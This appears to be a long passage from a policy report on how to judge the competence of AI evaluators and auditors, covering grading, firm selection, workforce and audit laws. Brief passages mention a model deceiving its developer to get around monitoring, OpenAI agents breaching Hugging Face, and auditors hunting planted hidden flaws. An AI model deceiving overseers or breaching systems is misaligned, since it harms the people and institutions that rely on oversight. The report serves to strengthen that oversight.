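If a take-home task would have a validity of 0.40 with perfect grading, and two graders' scores correlate at 0.5, its validity is 0.28 with one grader, 0.33 with two and 0.36 with four. More graders won't help if they all share a mistaken idea of good work.

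Outside graders may also know the candidates or want to hire them. AI companies and safety officials told Maria Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). Blind marking, in which graders don't see names or employers, reduces favouritism. Epoch AI says it similarly removes identifying details from parts of applications when it can (*Our Hiring Process*). But in such a small field, a grader may still recognise a candidate's project.

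A task with a known answer avoids more of the problem, because a layperson can mark it. An outside expert could build a small test harness with five deliberate faults, such as one that cuts off the model's answers, and write a marking sheet. The organisation could then count how many faults each candidate finds and how many sound parts they wrongly call faulty. This would show whether a candidate can find faults that the expert thought of, but not whether they can design a good test from scratch. The organisation would also need a new version once candidates started sharing the answers.

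A short first contract limits the damage from a bad choice. It produces better evidence than an interview only if someone can judge the finished work, so the organisation should book the outside graders for the contract's end date before the contract starts.

### AI help in take-home tasks

Employers differ on applicants' use of AI. CAISI asked applicants to certify that they had answered its written questions without AI. AISI lets applicants use AI as a support if their examples are true and come from their own experience. Apollo Research wants people who already use AI tools and coding agents fluently every day. The CAISI and AISI rules mostly concern what applicants say about themselves, while Apollo Research was describing the job, so the three conflict less than they seem to.

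For a take-home task, a ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would test a way of working that evaluators have largely abandoned. When METR investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and were left unsure whether the AI's account of the agents was true.

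If candidates may use AI, an employer could end up grading the AI's work instead of theirs. Strong models would bring weak candidates' answers closer to everyone else's, and the task would stop separating weak candidates from strong ones. The validity of 0.33 for work samples comes from studies of people who had no AI help, so it may be too high for a task that a model can do alone.

Epoch AI's results from November 2026 suggest what to test instead. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

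An employer could build a task around these weaknesses. For example, it could give a candidate 40 transcripts, a table of scores and a one-page AI summary that reports a modest improvement in the model's hacking ability. The transcripts would show that the model often stopped because it ran out of allowed steps, which is more important than the reported improvement. A good candidate would put that finding first and treat the scores as too low. Some sentences in the summary would be false, and the employer could count how many of them the candidate caught and how many true ones they rejected.

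An employer could test whether a candidate sticks to their first answer by waiting for that answer and then sending more data that contradicts the obvious explanation. The employer could then interview the candidate and ask them to explain their choices and change the analysis on the spot. Someone who had merely passed on a model's answer would probably struggle.

The employer should also give the task to the best available models, with no human help, and grade their answers blind alongside the candidates'. A candidate who scores no better than a model has shown little skill that the employer couldn't get from the model for less money. The employer should repeat this check after every major model release, because new models may be able to do a task that current ones can't.

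### Choosing a firm

Developers usually choose their own outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises this practice. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California has passed a law to create a registry of evaluators. Buyers may soon have a longer list to choose from as a result, but they will still need a way to decide whom to choose.

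A firm's list of clients won't show whether it is competent. Developers hire outsiders for many reasons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), one is to add capacity during intensive periods of testing, so a famous name on the list may mean only that the firm supplied extra staff. The firm's access may also have been limited. When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, its team had early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 but not the final one, and it couldn't fine-tune any of them. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything, though some people had assumed otherwise. A buyer should ask what the firm did for each client, which version of the model it tested and what access it had.

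The buyer should also ask who did the firm's past work. An audit firm's skill is mostly its staff's skill, and staff change jobs. If the two people behind a firm's best findings have left, its record is better evidence of their skill than of the firm's. The buyer can ask the firm to name the proposed team, say what each member contributed to past projects, and accept a contract that lets the buyer refuse substitutes.

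Sample reports are useful for the same reason. A firm can usually show how it reasons from results to conclusions, even if it has to remove confidential details. The buyer should ask for a report written by members of the proposed team, then interview them about what they tried that failed, what result would have changed their conclusion, and what they would do differently with today's models. Someone who only edited the report may not be able to answer at length.

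Maurice Chiodo's view of access helps explain his rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He told Krywko that an auditor who gets a million documents is no better off than one who gets nothing, because auditors most need access to people. To question a specialist in training data, an auditor has to know which answers are implausible and what to ask next. A team with nobody who has done that work may accept a wrong answer because it sounds technical.

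The rule is too strict if taken literally. One experienced person can cover several roles, and the six METR staff working inside Anthropic could hardly match every specialism there. The rule also conflicts with *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which recommends that AI auditors specialise in one or two areas. A buyer can follow both by assembling a team from several firms. Chiodo's rule is most useful for finding gaps. The buyer lists the roles that could have caused the suspected problem, asks who on the audit team could question each one, and decides whether any gap matters.

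### Where qualified people come from

Irwin (November 2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people had the right skills for the stricter audit schemes lawmakers were considering. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical questions and the related questions about companies' internal governance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, thought the problem could be solved but would take a concerted effort.

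A Massachusetts proposal would require outside evaluations of models about every four months. Five developers with two such models each would need about 30 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took six people eight weeks, the total would be 1,440 person-weeks, or about 31 people working full time. That is a small workforce, but it is almost three times the size of Apollo Research's whole evaluations team, which had 11 members in autumn 2025. Stein and colleagues studied audits in nine high-risk industries. By their own rough estimate, public bodies in a large jurisdiction might eventually need hundreds of staff.

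| Employer | Advertised pay for technical evaluators |
|---|---|
| METR, 2026 | $285,548–$503,116, before benefits |
| Apollo Research, 2025 | £100,000–£200,000 |
| AISI red team, 2026 | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 |

AISI can pay this much only by adding a large allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 on a base of £74,605. AISI also agreed a special recruitment process with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. In the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, credits the process with helping AISI compete for specialists. METR has raised its pay. An earlier notice offered researchers below senior level $158,000 to $276,000, and METR's current minimum is above that range.

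An agency that pays well may still not be hiring. None of CAISI's teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new acronym. In October the government was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). An agency in that position will find it hard to train new evaluators, however good its remaining staff are.

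People enter the field by several mostly informal routes. Apollo Research has no internships, but its staff mentor people on AI safety fellowships. METR used to offer a task bounty, and people who did very well could become candidates for a full-time job. CAISI's applied team takes research associates through a national fellowship. Newcomers can also build evaluations with free software and publish them. These routes suit people who can afford to work for little or no pay while they learn, which may be one reason there are few evaluators.

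AI developers are the other main source of evaluators. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AISI's technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know how companies build and run their models, which outsiders often have to guess. They may also have friends at the company they assess, or go on to work there. A buyer can use a former insider's knowledge and still ask someone else to sign the conclusion about that person's old employer.

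### Choosing between Firm A and Firm B

To choose an auditor for its coding model, the developer in the earlier example can ask both firms to name their teams, then check how well the members match the roles that could have produced the hidden flaw it fears. The firms' brands and staff biographies don't help it choose between them.

| Role at the developer | Firm A's counterpart | Firm B's counterpart |
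|---|---|---|
| Gathers and filters training code | Data engineer | None |
| Trains the model on coding tasks | Former developer employee | Academic who has trained small models |
| Builds the software around the model | Engineer | Engineer |
| Checks the model's code for security holes | Penetration tester | Penetration tester |

Firm B's gap matters because an attacker could have planted the flaw in the training code. The developer invites Firm B to add a specialist, and Firm B does.

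The developer then asks both teams the same interview questions, including what they would check if a model passed all 50 tests for security holes. Two of its engineers score the written answers separately, without knowing which firm gave them. Firm A scores slightly higher, but the developer doesn't give this much weight because its engineers may simply prefer people who think as they do.

A short paid trial provides better evidence. The developer has five old versions of its model. Its engineers later found serious faults in three of them, never disclosed those faults, and know of no serious faults in the other two. Each named team gets 48 person-hours to audit each version, with AI tools and the same access. At $150 an hour, the trial costs $36,000 per firm, about a sixth of the price of the 30-model exam described earlier.

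Firm A finds two of the three faults, Firm B finds one, and neither raises a false alarm. If the developer already knew that one firm detects 80% of faults and the other 20%, but had no idea which was which, it could now be 94% sure that Firm A is the better one. If the rates were 80% and 60%, it could be only 73% sure. Testing with three faults can reveal a very large difference between the firms' detection rates, but three are far too few to measure either rate.

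The developer hires Firm A under a contract it can cancel if any of the named team leaves. The developer still doesn't know how well Firm A will do on the real model. Its own engineers found all three faults in the trial, so each was possible to find, but it now fears a flaw that those engineers have looked for and missed.

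## How laws and oversight bodies define a qualified auditor

The developer in the earlier example set its own test for Firms A and B, and would suffer much of the harm itself if it chose badly. Lawmakers who require an audit want the public to rely on it too, so someone besides the developer has to make sure the auditor is competent. Most laws and official pledges so far don't assign anyone to do this.

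### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its House passed the bill 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

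Illinois SB 315 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California and New York already require developers of this size to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls that "a self-described policy commitment". *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, likewise treats independent verification as the significant new step.

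The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after the developer first meets the size test, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

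The Act only partly defines competence, which it says includes "experience employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The enrolled text is looser than the summary by Levi and colleagues, which says the auditor must have the expertise. An accounting firm that once hired two specialists for another project could argue that it qualifies, even if neither worked on the new audit. Firm A, which finds 80% of hidden flaws, and Firm B, which finds 20%, would both easily meet the requirement.

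The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accountancy, where the US accountants' professional institute publishes standards under that name for auditing private companies' financial statements. An AI auditor can borrow many of their practices, such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence, doubting what managers say and keeping records. But these standards don't cover how much elicitation is enough or how many clean test results justify concluding that a model is safe, and AI evaluators haven't agreed on either question.

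The Act has no fallback for missing standards, and no state agency is responsible for writing them. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the law, can recommend amendments in an annual report. The first report is due by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

In practice, the developer first decides who is qualified by choosing an auditor. The state's attorney general can later challenge that choice by suing a developer that "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit" as the Act requires. The attorney general would presumably have to persuade a court that an audit by an incompetent firm doesn't count. This should be possible if the firm had no technical staff. In a closer case, each side could find respectable experts to defend its view of the auditor's methods.

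The developer would pay any penalty, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act has no penalty for the auditor, and nobody has the power to stop the auditor from taking another client.

The attorney general would at least have audit reports to review. Each report must name the people involved, explain the methods and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluators have often left such details out of their reports. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and send copies to the state, but it may redact trade secrets and security details. It can also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. These restrictions may protect dangerous information,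 but they leave less evidence for anyone who later wants to check the auditor's work.

The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the Act, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor would not necessarily test the model, so even an excellent one could correctly report full compliance by a developer whose own tests had missed a hidden flaw. A certifier could do the same under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor still needs some technical skill to tell a serious risk assessment from a superficial one.

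### The White House accord and the developers' pledges

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for artificial intelligence. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers.

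The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That difficulty is real, and it is a reason to specify who would be capable of examining them.

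Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objected in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the signatories never defined who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

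In December, the government and the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to hire its external auditor, but no date exists for the auditor to finish, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The job had also changed slightly. In September, the outsider was to assess whether controls worked, but the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An accountant used to examining controls might do the first job well but not know how to begin the second.

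Under the accord, the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. No one else in the accord comes closer to judging the auditors than these directors. They can ask for a better auditor, but many will know less about model evaluation than the auditor does.

Some developers had made promises that go beyond the accord. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to stronger outside assessment by embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has since published its criteria for these evaluators, who should have expertise, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

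Those are sensible criteria, but Anthropic both writes and applies them. One of its evaluators is the consultancy Accenture, which had formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt its models. Accenture is so large that it may not depend much on Anthropic. A small non-profit with no commercial partnership could depend on a developer much more, if losing access would end its research. An outside body could reasonably judge either case differently.

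Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but judged that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. Nobody outside OpenAI can force it to provide that access, and the assessors may hesitate to complain because OpenAI could end the programme.

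### Proposals that would put someone in charge

New York bill S10373 goes much further than the Illinois law. It would require the state office that oversees frontier developers to accredit "third party verifiers" (New York State Senate, 2026). A verifier would need enough staff expertise in corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and would have to show that it could handle conflicts of interest. The office would write rules for revoking accreditation, and could bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave the verifier.

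The bill would let developers choose any financially independent verifier at first, but from 1 January 2029 they could use only accredited ones. The office would have until 1 July 2028 to write its rules. If it took until the deadline, it would have six months to examine every applicant, which is not long, especially if it wants to test them on models with planted flaws. The office would also have to review its rules every year and update them where the science or the market had changed, which would help keep methods from going out of date.

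"Sufficient expertise" is hardly more precise than "demonstrated competence", but a regulator would have to turn it into a test before the audits and could withdraw its approval later. The bill's sponsor introduced it on 15 May 2026, and it went to a Senate committee. If it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends in December, the sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

Under California bill SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations, now usually called independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's licence if it ignored its own plan, lost its independence, or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete.

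That last ground for removal suits AI auditors unusually well. The legal defence is risky because developers would want the certificate with the least trouble, and the organisations would compete for their fees, much as issuers of personal certificates compete for candidates. The legislature did not pass that version. Johnson reported that California has since passed a law to create a registry of evaluators, but being listed is evidence of skill only if somebody tests the evaluators first.

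The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included a subtitle on independent verification. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines several kinds of critical safety incident, including one in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Anyone checking whether a developer had reported every such incident would have to recognise deception in a transcript and decide whether the model was being tested at the time, which few compliance lawyers could do unaided.

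Neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, had become law by early December. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would judge the evaluators' competence when it hired them.

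European officials have been more specific about what an evaluator should know. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they are meeting duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models generally must use outside evaluators with significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in model evaluation, and suitable information security. The developer first decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria. The European Commission's AI Office can question the choice, and the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

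The code also has an exception for when qualified evaluators can't be found. A developer that searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, may go ahead without one. This avoids forcing developers to hire unqualified evaluators, but gives them little reason to help train more qualified ones.

The table compares these measures with two older audit laws and with American oversight of financial auditors.

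| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who judges competence | Criteria | Power to remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law; audits from 2028 | The developer, then possibly a court | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring experts | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | The developer and its board | None | The developer can end the contract |
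| New York S10373 | Bill | A state office | Expertise in compliance and model safety; handling of conflicts | The office could revoke accreditation |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Not passed in that form | Attorney general | An acceptable plan for checking risk; independence | Attorney general could revoke the licence |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; in use | The developer, with AI Office oversight | Expertise in the risk, evaluation skill, security | None over the profession; the Commission can use its own experts |
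| New York City hiring-tool law | In force | The employer | Independence only | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | The platform, with Commission oversight | Proven expertise in risk management and technical competence | None over the profession |
| US accounting oversight | In force | A dedicated board | Detailed professional standards | The board can bar people and firms |

### New York City required audits before it had auditors

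New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent, but the city set no requirement for their training, experience or technical ability. Since July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to help choose whom to hire or promote in the city must have an auditor test the software for bias at least once a year, and must publish a summary. The auditor can't have helped make or use the software and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

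The main calculation is simple:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group**

If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio. An auditor can calculate the ratio correctly and still mislead people, for example by using data pooled from several employers whose applicants are very different from the client's. The city allows pooled data in some circumstances, and deciding whether it suits the case takes more skill than calculating the ratio.

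For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and the required notices to job applicants from 13. Employers can largely decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted report broke the law or had nothing to audit.

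Groves also led an earlier interview study, *Auditing Work* (2024), about how this law worked in practice. She and her co-authors concluded that the city had not clearly defined an independent auditor, which left auditors, vendors and employers to settle the definition among themselves. Because so few reports were published, it was hard for clients to compare auditors' work and for careful auditors to build a reputation.

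In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but a difference that large suggests that the department lacked the skill or the time to notice problems. An official overseer can be as hard to judge as the auditors it oversees, and in this case people learned of the weakness only because the comptroller repeated the department's work.

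### European platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is more demanding. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. It can't do certain other work for the platform before or after the audit, and it can't serve the same client for more than ten years in a row.

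Under the Commission's detailed rules, the platform must check that a firm meets these conditions before hiring it. So the company under audit is again the first to judge whether its auditor is qualified. It is better informed than most who make that judgment, but it has no obvious reason to prefer the firm most likely to find problems.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms had done much of the work. These firms had the staff and procedures to examine hundreds of controls at a global company in a few months. They were less equipped to audit the Act's broadest duty, which is to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children's mental health, because there was no accepted measure of how much reduction was enough. Under the Commission's rules, platforms give auditors the benchmarks that the platforms use to monitor their own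 compliance, so an auditor with no better benchmark may end up judging a company by its own standards.

An AI auditor in Illinois will be in a very similar position, checking developers against frameworks that the developers wrote. The European audits have one advantage, which is that the Commission also investigates platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over matters including its advertising records and researchers' access to data. Someone could compare such decisions with what the platform's auditor had said about the same duties. The Commission can be wrong too, and X disputed the decision, but a few dozen comparisons would be some of the first outside evidence on which audit firms do good work.

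### How accountants' auditors get audited

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a body that would audit AI auditors. An obvious model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Until then, American accounting firms had reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review around the time Enron collapsed.

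A firm has to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it audits a company listed in the United States. Inspectors make yearly visits to firms with more than 100 such clients and visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They select some audits that look risky and others at random. They read the auditor's working papers, which the firm must keep for seven years, and question the team. The board can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration.

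The inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, but they don't usually redo the audit. They found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

| | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All firms inspected | 46% | 39% |
| Four largest firms | 26% | 20% |

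A client's sales records can be right even if the auditor failed to test them properly, so these figures don't mean that two in five companies published false accounts. The inspection figures from Doxey and colleagues show only one correction to published accounts for about every 19 deficient audits. Inspectors also deliberately choose audits where they expect problems, so the deficiency rate among all audits is probably lower. A deficiency rate measures whether auditors follow the standards, and is little guide to how often they detect errors.

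Inspections also give auditors a reason to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to review, with help from former and current PCAOB staff, and revised some of the audit papers. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for staff cheating on training exams. EY paid $100 million in 2022 after its accountants cheated on ethics exams. An organiser of exams for AI auditors should expect similar attempts to find out which flaws it has planted, possibly by experienced professionals at respected firms.

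### Whether the model works for AI

PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed written standards. If an auditor relied on a client's stock records without testing them, an inspector can cite the requirement the auditor missed. An inspector of AI audits could make some similar criticisms now. Almost anyone would consider it a mistake to tune prompts on the same tasks that supply the final score, or to leave the solutions where the model can access them.

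An inspector with a checklist would struggle to judge the hardest cases. The inspector would have found nothing to criticise in an evaluator who ran GPT-5.6 Sol through ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, despite the low score it produced, but might have given a deficiency to one who changed the harness, for departing from the accepted method. While standards are unsettled, the inspector's deficiency rate would include differences of opinion as well as real failures, and auditors might learn to avoid such disagreements by doing whatever the inspector expected.

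Brundage and colleagues suggested having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This needs no agreement on method, because the second auditor looks for flaws and not for departures from a standard. If both auditors work independently, and engineers confirm every flaw they report, the first auditor's detection rate is roughly:

**estimated detection rate = flaws both auditors found ÷ flaws the second auditor found**

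Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Suppose the first auditor reports 9 ways around a model's safeguards, the second reports 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10, so its estimated detection rate is 60%. If the 9 flaws it found are 60% of the total, there are about 15. The two auditors found 13 between them, so they probably both missed about two.

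The estimate of the first auditor's rate is rough because the second list has only ten flaws. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The estimate will also be too high if both auditors use the same tools and miss the same things, as with Firms E and F. The method needs a job that turns up many flaws, such as attacking safeguards. If a model has a single hidden flaw and neither auditor finds it, the rate can't be calculated, because it would be 0 ÷ 0.

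A bigger difference from accounting is the number of audits. PCAOB inspectors can choose from thousands, but if five developers each commission one audit a year, an AI inspector will have only five a year to choose from. An auditor who did all five every year would need 164 years to complete the roughly 820 audits needed for the earlier comparison of two auditors.

An oversight body could get around this by planting flaws itself. It would have some advantages over a private organiser, because it could require every registered auditor to take part, ask developers for older models with known faults, and keep the answers secret by law. But it would have to hire people who can build good tests, and they would come from the same small group as the auditors, so the shortage of qualified staff mentioned earlier would affect both.

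Nobody has set up such a body for AI auditors. Even the PCAOB isn't secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work into the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the provision didn't survive in the Senate. A new agency for AI auditors would have few clients and little history, so it would be much easier to close.

### Public, private and mixed auditors

A government can avoid licensing private auditors by testing models itself. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. They suggest that private firms under public oversight can audit governance and security, since such audits are already well established elsewhere, and run tests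 that need only ordinary access to a model.

This division fits the evidence on competence fairly well. Accounting and security firms have had decades of feedback on whether controls work, which gives buyers some basis for trusting them with similar tasks at an AI company, but they have had very little feedback on hidden flaws in models. A public institute that tests every major model would at least see more cases than any single private firm, and it could keep a confidential record of what each test missed.

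The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release and a profession of private assessors would develop from scratch. The institute argues that government-run assessment could be faster because there are only about five frontier developers. Training and accrediting a whole profession does seem inefficient for so few clients.

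But the same analysis identifies the weakness of a public evaluator. Under the framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. A developer can replace a weak private auditor the next year, but developers and the public would have no alternative to a weak CAISI if it were the only public evaluator.

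Governments may also choose evaluators for reasons unrelated to skill. Curi reported that some outside evaluators have been criticised for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its supporters work on AI risk. Such ties might raise fair questions about independence, but they aren't evidence of how many flaws an evaluator finds. An accreditor allowed to refuse applicants for vague "conflicts" could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators in a field that has few.

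A mixed system can limit the damage from either kind of failure. A private firm could audit the developer's controls while a public institute tested the model, and they could share their reports. The institute could also repeat a few private audits each year, and an outside auditor could occasionally repeat one of the institute's. New York's comptroller rechecked the work of the city's enforcement department in roughly this way, and learned more than anyone had from the department's own account.

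### Who would gain from each rule

Most people arguing about auditors' qualifications have something to gain from the answer. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of their work. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, so it would meet many such requirements sooner than a new competitor. Another technology auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and added that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

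Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the accreditation that established firms already hold mostly covers management systems and security controls. A rule that counted it as proof of competence to evaluate models would help those firms more than the public. Desai acknowledges part of this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have necessary skills and that neither group is automatically qualified for everything.

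Non-profit groups have interests too. Specialist evaluators such as METR would gain from rules that emphasised technical skill and deep access, and might lose from rules that required an accounting firm's procedures and insurance. Fathom, which has promoted independent verification organisations, would gain influence if states adopted them. Public-interest groups that favour government evaluators don't stand to win contracts, though some of their staff may hope to work for the agencies they propose. These groups' arguments may still be right, but their interests are a reason to prefer criteria that outsiders can check, such as how well an auditor finds planted flaws, over criteria that happen to describe the people proposing them.

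Developers gain most from choosing their own auditors. They can protect secrets, avoid delays, hire people who understand their systems, and pass over auditors known for awkward findings. At the White House, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start and not "the only thing we will ever do", according to Duball. Its text says that some of the measures might eventually become law. A developer with a strong safety team might even welcome strict rules, since weaker rivals would find them harder to meet.

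For now, a developer that wants its auditor taken seriously can do more than any of these measures requires. Before signing the contract, it could publish its reasons for choosing the auditor, the names of the proposed team, any business ties, and the team's results on a test with known answers. In Illinois, the attorney general would then have better evidence than a list of past clients for judging whether the auditor has "demonstrated competence".
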